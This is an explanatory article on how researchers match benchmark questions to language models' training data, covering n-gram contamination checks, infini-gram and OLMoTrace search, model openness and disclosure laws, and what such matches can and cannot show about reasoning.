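# Matching Benchmark Questions to Pretraining Data: What It Explains About Language Model Reasoning, and Where It Fails

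## What it means to explain reasoning by matching test questions to training data

Matching benchmark questions to pretraining data is one way to explain why a language model solves a reasoning problem. Because the model learns from text, a researcher can search that text for the problem, or for something like it, and test whether the matches predict the model's answers. Researchers have tried this on arithmetic, school mathematics, programming exercises and trivia.

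### Models, training data and benchmarks

A language model predicts how a text continues. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where the next word might well be "blue" or "clear" but probably not "refrigerator". The model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

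In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights on an enormous body of documents, the pretraining corpus, so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, describes two further stages, which together make up post-training. The model first learns from prompts paired with good responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. For mathematics and code, a program can produce this score by checking whether the answer is right.

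In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document these stages in unusual detail for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining text at 5.93 trillion tokens, about 24 terabytes, and its post-training data at 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes, both too large for anyone to read through. Between the two stages, Olmo 3 goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, which the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so a search that covers only ordinary web text will miss some of the most likely places to find a benchmark-like problem.

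A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. GSM8K, which comes up often in this literature, consists of school mathematics word problems. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. But Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that published reasoning scores mostly count final answers.

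Contamination is the presence of benchmark test items in the training data. Researchers usually check for it by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that the developers of GPT-3 treated a shared 13-gram as contamination, while the developers of GPT-4 used a shared run of 50 characters. Other searches compare texts by meaning. Both kinds of search require the training data, and outside researchers' access to it depends on how the developer released the model.

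*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as one where outsiders can only send text in and get text back, as with ChatGPT in a browser. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read its probabilities, but the developer doesn't release the training data. A fully open model comes with the data too. Olmo 3 is one, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents another, for which every training dataset is public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reviewed general-purpose text models available up to late August 2026 and counted 27 releases with open weights. Another 14 also gave substantial access to training code and to data resources, or to information that would let outsiders reproduce the model.

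### One right answer, several possible origins

Take a simple problem: a train covers 120 km in 1.5 hours; what is its speed? The model answers 80 km/h, which is correct. Now suppose that its training data contained one of these texts:

- the same sentence, word for word, with the answer after it;
- the same problem about a cyclist, who covers 30 km in 1.5 hours and so rides at 20 km/h;
- a page that teaches the reader to divide distance by time, with no train and no cyclist in it.

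A correct answer earns the same point on the benchmark however the model reaches it. If the model had trained on the first text, it could simply recall the answer. The cyclist problem doesn't contain the answer, 80, but the model could reuse the pattern of its solution with new numbers. From the teaching page, the model would have to apply a general method to a case the page doesn't mention.

Hartmann and colleagues observe that we cannot tell from a correct answer to a factual question whether the model memorized it, reasoned its way to it, or made it up and happened to be right. The same problem arises in mathematics. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave the right answer to a school mathematics problem when the experimenters had removed the entire chain of thought. The models may have computed the answer inside the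 network, or they may have recalled a test item that had leaked into the training data.

All of these texts have counterparts in real corpora. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a word-for-word copy of a test item an exact duplicate. The cyclist problem would be a semantic duplicate, a training item that has the same logical structure as the test item but different surface details, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found, for example, that Olmo 3's training data contained a function that does the same job as the solution to a programming exercise on flattening a nested list, with different code and a different description.

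*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which documents most influenced two models' worked answers to simple mathematics problems. These documents often included text or code that, like the teaching page, shows how to do the calculation, but they almost never included the answer itself. The distinction between the cyclist and the teaching page is not sharp, though, because Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training text as a duplicate if it supplies the insight that the test problem needs, and a clear enough page on speed might qualify.

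Researchers also disagree about what counts as "reasoning". Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the problem. They distinguish it from memorization, which is near-exact retrieval, and from what they call comprehension, a learned association that survives rewording. By that standard, the train problem barely tests reasoning, because one fixed division solves it. Ruis and colleagues, however, count two-step sums and finding the slope of a line as reasoning tasks. Some of the disagreement over whether models "really" reason is about this definition, and searching the training data cannot resolve that part.

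### Three questions that run together

People who use training data to explain a model's answers tend to conflate three questions: whether the test question or a similar one was in the data, whether its frequency there predicts success, and how the model computes the answer. Someone who says "it saw the problem, so it memorized the answer" or "the problem wasn't in the data, so the model reasoned" is inferring the answer to the third question from the answer to the first.

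If the training data is public, a search can largely settle whether a test question appears in it, but a match may establish very little. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, describes an n-gram check that flagged over 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. The researchers inspected the overlaps and found the source passages in the training data but not the questions and answers, so the model had seen background information but had no answers to recite.

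A negative result depends on what the search counted as a match. A search for the wording of a problem about a train won't find the same problem written about a cyclist. Nwadike and colleagues add a thought experiment about how many similar problems a model has seen. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next by routine pattern completion, even if neither has seen the test question itself.

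A correlation between a model's success on a question and the number of similar questions in the corpus could come from recall or from practice. For example, a corpus with many speed problems should also teach a model the method for solving them better. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* that practice could explain their own plots of performance against corpus counts.

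Models may also do better on common questions because those questions are easier. The GPT-3 report describes a possible case in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical common sense. The overlap check flagged 29% of its questions, and the model scored 3 percentage points lower without them. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop despite having much less capacity to memorize, so the researchers suspected that the questions crowdworkers had copied from web pages were easier, though they could not prove it.

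The training corpus gives only indirect evidence of what the network computes. In the train example, the weights might store the whole problem together with "80 km/h", or they might implement something that divides. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish between memorizing an algorithm as a description, which the model can recite, and memorizing it as a behaviour, which the model can carry out. A model could correctly state that speed is distance divided by time and still get 120 divided by 1.5 wrong. Finding the teaching page in its training data doesn't show whether it can do the division.

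### From overlap checks to frequency counts

Researchers first matched test questions to training data to check whether benchmarks had leaked into it. One of the first teams to train a language model on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, found a training document that overlapped with one of its test sets and removed it. OpenAI measured overlap for GPT-2 after training. For GPT-3, it tried to remove benchmark overlaps beforehand, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. To estimate the effect on scores, OpenAI built a "clean" version of each benchmark, without any question that shared a 13-gram with the training data, and compared the results. On most benchmarks the difference was negligible.

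The same report contains a small search that comes closer to explaining reasoning. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. The researchers searched the training data for the test problems, written either with symbols or with the operation spelled out, and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Even if the model had recalled all of these, recall would account for less than one percentage point of either score. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a misremembered table.

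The argument holds for verbatim copies in those two formats. But the search would have missed a sum set out in columns, and the researchers did not count similar sums with other numbers.

Two years later, researchers had shifted their attention from whole test questions to their parts. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) compared a model's arithmetic on numbers that are common in the corpus and on rare ones, and Wang and colleagues later correlated model probabilities with counts of related phrases. Ippolito and colleagues (2022) checked a model's output, rather than test questions, against its training data to block verbatim copying.

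### The steps of the procedure

Carried through in full, an explanation of this kind takes five steps:

1. Get the data the developer trained the model on, from every stage.
2. Decide what counts as a match: the same wording, the same problem in other words, or a text that teaches the method.
3. Count the matches for each question and see whether the counts predict the model's answers.
4. Test for cause, by changing the matched text in training or by estimating its effect.
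5. Work out what the result implies about how the model reaches its answers.

Many studies stop at the second or third step. For example, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" stopped at the second step when checking GPT-3's arithmetic and inferred the rest from the model's errors.

The fourth step shows that a text made a difference, which neither its presence nor its frequency can show, but it does not show how the model computes its answer. Suppose a developer retrains the model without the cyclist problem and it now fails the train problem. The cyclist text evidently mattered, but the model could have learned from it either a template with slots for two numbers or the idea of dividing distance by time.

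## Which models can be checked: closed, open-weight and fully open

Checking a model's answers against its training data first requires the data, which most developers don't release. The later steps also require access to the model itself, and developers differ in how much access they give.

Suppose a model answers the train problem with 90 km/h instead of 80. The text shows only that the answer is wrong, while the token probabilities show whether 80 was a close second or had almost no probability. The number of similar problems in the corpus might predict that difference. Researchers estimate how much one document contributed to an answer by computing gradients, which measure how a prediction changes when each weight changes slightly. This requires both the weights and the document. Checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during training, also help because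 they can show whether the model could already solve the problem before it trained on a matching text.

| Task | What it needs | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find matches | Text from every training stage, in searchable form | No | No | Yes, once someone has indexed it |
| Correlate matches with answers | Match counts, plus answers or (better) token probabilities | Answers, few probabilities, no counts | Answers and probabilities, no counts | Yes |
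| Estimate a document's influence | The document, the weights and their gradients | No | Weights and gradients, no documents | Yes |
| Follow an ability through training | Checkpoints and the order of the data | No | Rarely | Often |
| Retrain with a text added or removed | Data, training code and computing power | No | Can add a text, can't remove one | Yes, for those who can pay for the computing |
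| Study how the network computes an answer | The network's internal states | No | Yes | Yes |

### Closed models

Developers of closed models often describe their data in a single phrase. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) quote Google's description of Gemini's training data: "data from web documents, books, and code". That description would fit almost any modern corpus, and nobody can use it to check whether the data contains a particular benchmark question.

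Even with access to the pretraining corpus, a researcher would struggle to use a closed model's answers. Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles, which they call the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

A developer can change the system behind a product name, or withdraw it. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since become unavailable, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Someone matching questions to data could easily pair a corpus with answers from a version trained on different data. In a lawsuit, the New York Times claimed that GPT-4 could reproduce a hundred newspaper articles almost word for word, but Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 it no longer reproduced them exactly. They suspect further post-training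 or an output filter, either of which could hide the memorization without any change to the pretraining data.

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of telling which part of a product produced the answer. A chat product may add a hidden system prompt (developer instructions placed before the user's question), search the web, call a calculator or filter the output. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model on its own. If a chat product finds the train problem on the web and copies the answer, it doesn't matter whether that page was in the training data.

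The information restriction problem is that closed models mostly return only text. Some developers' programming interfaces also return probabilities for the model's answer. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early commercial model, that has let users look up the probability of any token they choose. So a researcher can't look up how likely "80" was when the model wrote "90". Asking the model doesn't help either, because it has no direct access to its output probabilities, and any figure it gives may not match them.

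These obstacles are less serious for data matching than the missing corpus. A developer could remove most of them by keeping old versions available and offering the language model without the surrounding product. A researcher with the corpus but no probabilities could still test, more crudely, whether match counts predict which questions the model answers correctly. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models as existence proofs. If a closed model solves a problem, then some system can solve it, but that doesn't tell us where the solution came from.

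### Why weights are no substitute for the text

An open-weight model avoids these obstacles because the researcher can run a fixed copy without search or hidden prompts. The researcher can measure the model's token probabilities but cannot correlate them with the pretraining data, which is not public.

A model's weights hold some of its pretraining text, but they are far too small to hold all of it. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its pretraining text takes up about 24 terabytes, some 375 times as much. The weights also have no separate entry for each document that a program could look up. Training adjusts the same weights repeatedly for different texts, so the only way to get a text back out is to prompt the model and see whether it continues with the original wording.

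Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured how often this works. They took sequences from the training data of six model families, gave each model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The code model StarCoder had the highest success rate, at nearly 10%. Ravichander and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the figure at about 1% of the training data.

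Chen and colleagues also worked under favourable conditions, because they already had the corpus and so knew which prompts to use and what the right continuation was. With an ordinary open-weight model, a researcher would have to guess both. If the model fails to continue a test question, the question may still have been in the data. A later section covers subtler tests of this kind, but none of them recovers the corpus.

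Another option is to count matches in a public corpus and assume the model's own corpus is similar. This may work reasonably well for common words and phrases, because many developers draw on the same public web pages, and a phrase that is common in one large crawl is probably common in another. It works much less well for a single test question, because a developer's choice to keep or filter out one page can change the count from zero to one or from one to zero.

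Developers also train on material that no public crawl contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists licensed archives, records of how customers use the developer's products, text that paid workers write and text that other models generate. The last two could well include benchmark-like problems with worked solutions. Failing to find the train problem in a stand-in corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw it, and finding a copy there doesn't prove that the model did.

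### What developers disclose

A developer that keeps its data private can still run the search itself and publish the result. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024. Nine developers passed a deliberately low bar. Four of them, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI, Together AI and the BigCode project, had released their training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple, had published either an analysis or a description of how they removed test items beforehand. Of the remaining 21, Google had published an analysis with too little detail to interpret, and the rest had published none.

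Disclosure seems to have worsened since then. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, all of which had passed the earlier survey with older models. The two studies used different criteria, so the results don't prove that these four stopped checking. Wan and colleagues also left out non-profit and academic developers, which build many of the fully open models.

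Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. Five of the indicators cover the data's size, its languages, its subject matter, outside access to it, and instructions detailed enough to rebuild it. Companies satisfied 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models many researchers use, each satisfied only the indicator for data size.

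Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public benchmark should also publish overlap statistics or the data. Publishing statistics would be a real improvement and wouldn't require the developer to give away anything valuable, but readers would have to trust them. OpenAI reported no contamination for GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. An outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but nobody outside OpenAI can determine the cause without the data. A single overlap percentage also depends on the developer's own definition of a match. Researchers couldn't use it to work out how many problems like the train problem the corpus contains, which they need to know to calculate the correlation.

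### Whether disclosure laws help

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither would make the data searchable. The EU's AI Act asks providers of general-purpose models for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. Providers can name their sources in a summary, but researchers need the text itself to find a particular question.

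California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information that developers must disclose. The central requirement, quoted in the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), is a "high-level summary of the datasets". Lawfare says this summary must include details such as the data's general sources and approximate size. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An artist who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular drawing may learn only the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it.

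If a training-data summary named a public collection of school mathematics problems, a benchmark researcher could search that collection for matching questions. But the researcher still wouldn't know which parts the developer kept, how often the model was trained on them, or what else the corpus contained.

The law's future is also uncertain. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn it in December 2025, and a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, but Popular AI found no published decision by November 28. Even if California wins completely, the law would give researchers only summaries of the training data.

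### Why developers withhold their data

Ravichander and colleagues give proprietary, legal and reputational reasons for the secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A searchable corpus would let any author look for their own books and use the results in court.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their training data secret. Two companies can start from the same web pages and end up with very different models because they chose, cleaned and mixed the text differently. A rival with the finished corpus could skip that work. xAI makes a version of this argument in its lawsuit, claiming trade-secret protection for the material it has collected, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from CAIDP, which supports the California law.

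Sometimes a developer may not be free to publish its training data. A licence to train on a newspaper's archive doesn't necessarily include the right to put it online, and publishing records of users' conversations would raise privacy problems. A company generally gets credit in the index if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

Still, these pressures don't fully explain how little most companies disclose. IBM satisfied all five indicators for data properties, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on what each company chooses. The choice may have been easier for IBM because it sells mainly to other businesses, and companies in the index with that focus were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. IBM met one of the five indicators by giving a third party direct access to its data, which suggests a compromise other developers could try,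 where an outside auditor searches the corpus and the corpus stays private.

### Models with public training data

The six families that Chen and colleagues tested all have known pretraining data.

| Family | Sizes they tested (billions of weights) | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.16 to 12 | The Pile |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | RedPajama |
| StarCoder | 1 to 7 | The Stack, which is all code |
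| Olmo 1 | 1 and 7 | Dolma |
| Olmo 2 | 1 to 32 | OLMo-Mix and a second mixture |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 | Dolma 3 |

Michaelov and colleagues add SmolLM, a family of small models, to the most open group, and Apertus 1.5 belongs there too. In March 2026 Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion weights and a different network design, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI news*. Ai2's most recent announcements, from August to November 2026, include new software for training larger models but no successor to Olmo 3. Some of the 14 more-open releases mentioned in the first section may offer only enough information to rebuild the data.

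A developer may publish the scripts that collected and filtered the text instead of the text itself, perhaps to avoid redistributing other people's work. Anyone can run the scripts, but the rebuilt corpus may differ from the original because web pages change and disappear. If the page with the cyclist problem has gone offline since the developer collected it, a search of the rebuilt corpus won't find the problem, even though the model was trained on it.

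Pretraining text is hard to search even when researchers have the files. A drive that reads 500 megabytes per second would need over 13 hours to go through Olmo 3's 24 terabytes once, and a benchmark may contain thousands of questions. Researchers therefore rely on an index, built in advance to make each search much faster. One indexing tool, infini-gram, has a public service that counts how often a sequence of tokens occurs in several of these corpora. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, that service didn't cover Olmo 3, so they couldn't look up the family with the newest data. Searching by meaning takes a different kind of index and more computing, but Spiesberger and colleagues ran such a search on Olmo 3's data.

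A release can also leave out the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may not keep good track of the data from every stage even internally. This gap is serious for mathematics and code, because post-training often uses problems that look like benchmark questions. For reinforcement learning, developers also need to publish the tasks and the programs that check the answers. Even then, the record is incomplete because the model also learns from its own attempts, and a list of tasks doesn't show which solutions it tried or which ones earned a high score.

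Olmo 3 has a more complete public training record than most models. Ai2 announced it with access to every training stage, checkpoint and dataset, and the release includes a 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning. A researcher can therefore look for the train problem separately in the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data. However, if another company's model generated some of that data, the researcher can find the generated text but not what the other model was trained on.

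Most people want explanations of models that researchers can't check. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Olmo 3, called its larger version the best base model with 32 billion weights in his newsletter post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), but acknowledged that "these aren't huge models". Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* names two long-standing obstacles to open research, the performance gap between closed and open models and the scarcity of fully open ones. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and xAI don't disclose basic facts such as model size, so we can't say how much larger the leading closed models are.

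A finding about Olmo 3 gives only weak grounds for predicting how much a closed model has memorized. Chen and colleagues found that larger models within a family repeat more of their training text, but that the share of sequences a model could repeat exactly differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. Even with the same developer and model size, Olmo 3 had a lower rate than Olmo 2, which they attribute to Olmo 3's larger corpus.

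## Searching for the same wording

Once researchers have the training data, they need to decide what counts as a match. The simplest rule requires the test question and the training text to share a run of words or characters. A program can apply this rule to trillions of tokens, and anyone who applies it to the same data will get the same result. But the result depends heavily on how long the run has to be.

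### How string matching works

The program first normalizes both texts, usually by making everything lowercase and deleting punctuation, so that a stray comma doesn't prevent a match. It then cuts the test question into overlapping n-grams and looks each one up in the training data. It flags the question if it finds one of them, or a large enough share of them.

The train problem, "A train covers 120 km in 1.5 hours; what is its speed?", has 12 words. With n set to 8, it gives five n-grams, the first running from "A" to "hours" and the last from "km" to "speed". Here is how the search would treat four possible training texts:

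| Training text | Longest shared run | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 12 words | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "A train travels 120 km in 1.5 hours; what is its speed?" | 9 words | Flag | Flag | Miss |
| "A cyclist covers 30 km in 1.5 hours; what is her speed?" | 6 words | Flag | Miss | Miss |
| "A car uses 9 litres to drive 100 km in 1.5 hours; what is its fuel consumption?" | 7 words | False alarm | No flag | No flag |

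At n = 12, the search misses the copy because one verb was changed. Lowering n to 8 catches the copy, and lowering it to 6 also catches the cyclist question, but brings in a question about fuel. The fuel question shares a longer run of words with the train problem than the cyclist question does, so any n low enough to flag the cyclist question also flags the fuel question. At n = 4, "what is its speed" would match all kinds of physics exercises.

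Normalization can also cause errors. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5 hours" into "15 hours", so two train problems that differ only in these times would count as exact copies. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, the model had to remove symbols inserted into words, but the overlap check ignored those symbols. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the check flagged 86% of the test's items, many of them incorrectly.

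### The rules developers use

For GPT-2, OpenAI calculated the percentage of a test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training data, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. For GPT-3, it flagged individual questions. It set n to the 5th percentile of question length, in words, for each benchmark, but generally kept it between 8 and 13. Word puzzles were too short for this, so OpenAI used 2-grams, which mostly caught trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak".

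OpenAI used a slightly different rule when it tried to remove test questions before training GPT-3. It deleted each matching 13-gram along with a 200-character window around it, but ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than 10 training documents, because most of these were well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. This exception would also have spared a test question that more than 10 websites had copied, which is the kind a model is most likely to memorize.

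The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a check that takes less computation. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character substrings from each test question, and flagged the question if any of them occurred in the training data. If half of a long question's substrings were in the data, all three picks would miss about one time in eight. OpenAI used the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. The train problem has 40 characters, so changing a single letter would prevent a match. The report acknowledges that the check can miss matches and raise false alarms. It also says that leaving the answers out of the comparison may have added false alarms, because a match on the question alone doesn't show that the model saw the solution.

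A flag based on one match treats a shared sentence and a complete copy alike. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead measures how much of a question occurs in the corpus. It takes a 50-character substring starting at each word and calculates

η = (substrings found in the corpus) / (all substrings of the question).

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. This works well for long questions, but the train problem has only 54 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so it gives just two substrings, and both contain "covers". If the corpus has "travels" instead, η is zero and the question counts as clean.

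A question can also get a high η because it consists of several common phrases that occur in unrelated documents. The survey describes a rule called Longest-Match, which avoids this by counting only the tokens in the longest matching stretch.

### How to search trillions of tokens

Infini-gram indexes the corpus with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. It uses a suffix array because a table counting every n-gram in trillions of tokens would be too large to build.

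Take a corpus that consists of the words "the train left and the train stopped". Its sorted list is:

1. and the train stopped
2. left and the train stopped
3. stopped
4. the train left and the train stopped
5. the train stopped
6. train left and the train stopped
7. train stopped

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so "the train" takes up entries 4 and 5. A program can find the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, and their positions give the count. Each search takes about 43 halvings for a list of five trillion positions. The same list works for an n-gram of any length.

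The index stores only the positions in sorted order and one copy of the text. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports a total of 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for the five trillion tokens indexed. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the tool counted an n-gram in under 20 milliseconds on average.

Building the index is the most resource-intensive step. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed about 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, which took 52 terabytes of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. A university group can do this, but it is a substantial undertaking.

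### OLMoTrace

In April 2025, Ai2 used infini-gram to build OLMoTrace, which searches for the model's answer rather than for the test question. It shows users which parts of an Olmo model's response occur word for word in its training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For Olmo 2's 32-billion-parameter chat model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every training stage.

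OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest run starting at each token of the response that also occurs in the training data, and drops runs that lie inside longer ones. Runs can't cross the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the runs made of the rarest tokens. To rank them, it multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data, so long runs with unusual words come first. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23 runs.
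3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight.

The first step is fast because the list is sorted. If the rest of the response isn't in the corpus, the program can still find where it would belong alphabetically. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

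Liu and colleagues report that Olmo solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, an American school competition, and that OLMoTrace found one line of the solution word for word in the post-training data. The line is a calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The model could have learned the line from that data. But many combinatorics exercises need the same calculation, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem, or that it recalled the number instead of calculating it.

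OLMoTrace warns in its limitations section that retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output". They aren't supporting evidence for what the model wrote either. Elsewhere, the paper justifies its method with the heuristic that training texts sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. That may be reasonable for a long, unusual run of words, but OLMoTrace doesn't test it.

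### Matches that are only common phrases

OLMoTrace needs its second step because ordinary text is full of accidental matches. Barmina and colleagues wanted prompts that didn't occur in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so they searched it for 2,000 everyday English sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers. They discarded 826 because the whole sentence occurred in the data. Some of these matches may have come from copies of Tatoeba, but people also write many of the same short sentences independently.

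They then had three models continue the remaining sentences, along with others from sources the models hadn't trained on. They traced the output with SimpleTrace, their own version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure. On average, the longest run an output shared with the training data was 13 to 18 tokens. A shared run of 13 tokens is therefore normal, so we can't treat it as a sign of copying. Some outputs appeared in full in the training data, but most of these were short, such as "Thank you!". At most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete matches of at least 50 tokens.

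Common phrases such as "What is the sum of the" or "round your answer to two decimal places" could link a benchmark question to thousands of unrelated exercises. For a word problem about a train, a shared passage that includes the train, both numbers and the question is much better evidence that the two texts are related, because few people would write that combination by chance.

### Copied wording in chains of thought

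Researchers can use the same tools to see which parts of a model's reasoning repeat its training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced 26,382 English answers from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, which was asked to reason step by step about moral dilemmas. Only about 3.1% of the tokens were in runs that matched the training data, and most of these were in the intermediate reasoning rather than the final decision. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data by almost the same amount.

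Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from its training data instead of reproducing it. The similar overlap in correct and incorrect answers counts against the idea that the model succeeded by copying text. The 3.1% is weaker evidence, because the search can't detect paraphrases and, if they kept OLMoTrace's usual filter, it discarded most of the common runs before counting. Moral dilemmas may also differ from mathematics, where a model can reuse a standard calculation word for word.

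Their results support searching every stage of training. Post-training data supplied 2.8% of the documents they retrieved for English answers, although it makes up only about 0.05% of the documents in the index. They suggest this is because post-training data contains explanations written in a style similar to that of the model's answers.

Even a very short familiar phrase may affect a model's chain of thought. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a smaller Olmo 2 model how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. The right answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". For each token, they ranked the model's 20 most likely choices by probability and by how often each followed the preceding words in a training corpus. Here the two rankings agreed closely, which suggests that the model continued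 a familiar phrase instead of counting.

In one setting, they attributed 67% of the wrong tokens mainly to familiar phrases of this kind. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the method compares three possible sources of memorization and picks the one with the highest correlation. They also counted phrases in Dolma 1.7, but Olmo 2 was trained on a different mixture. Even if they're right about the cause, "appearing 5" isn't evidence that the model had seen this question before.

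### Near copies that an exact search misses

Changing a few words can make a copied text very hard to find. This is a particular problem for code, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026) tested this on a collection of 100,000 code snippets. They took fragments of known snippets, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and checked how high each search method ranked the original. A score of 100 means the original always came first.

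OLMoTrace's method scored higher than the paper's own method on 7-token fragments (26.1 to 10.5), but lower on 60-token fragments (44.3 to 89.6). A 7-token fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so it usually still matches exactly. A longer fragment contains several, and each one interrupts the match, leaving only short pieces that many other programs share. The paper's own method first searches for similar code and then compares many small pieces of each candidate, so a changed name affects only the pieces that contain it. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because this method's scores appear to come from a mixture of altered and unaltered fragments.

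In ordinary benchmark questions, small changes of wording seem to hide fewer matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that accepts similar words in place of identical ones. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 test questions, and the softer search flagged another 36. The researchers checked these 36 by hand and classed some as real contamination and others as shared templates or false alarms. Because the softer search still compares texts phrase by phrase, it would probably miss a completely rewritten problem. Finding such problems requires searching by meaning, which the next section covers.

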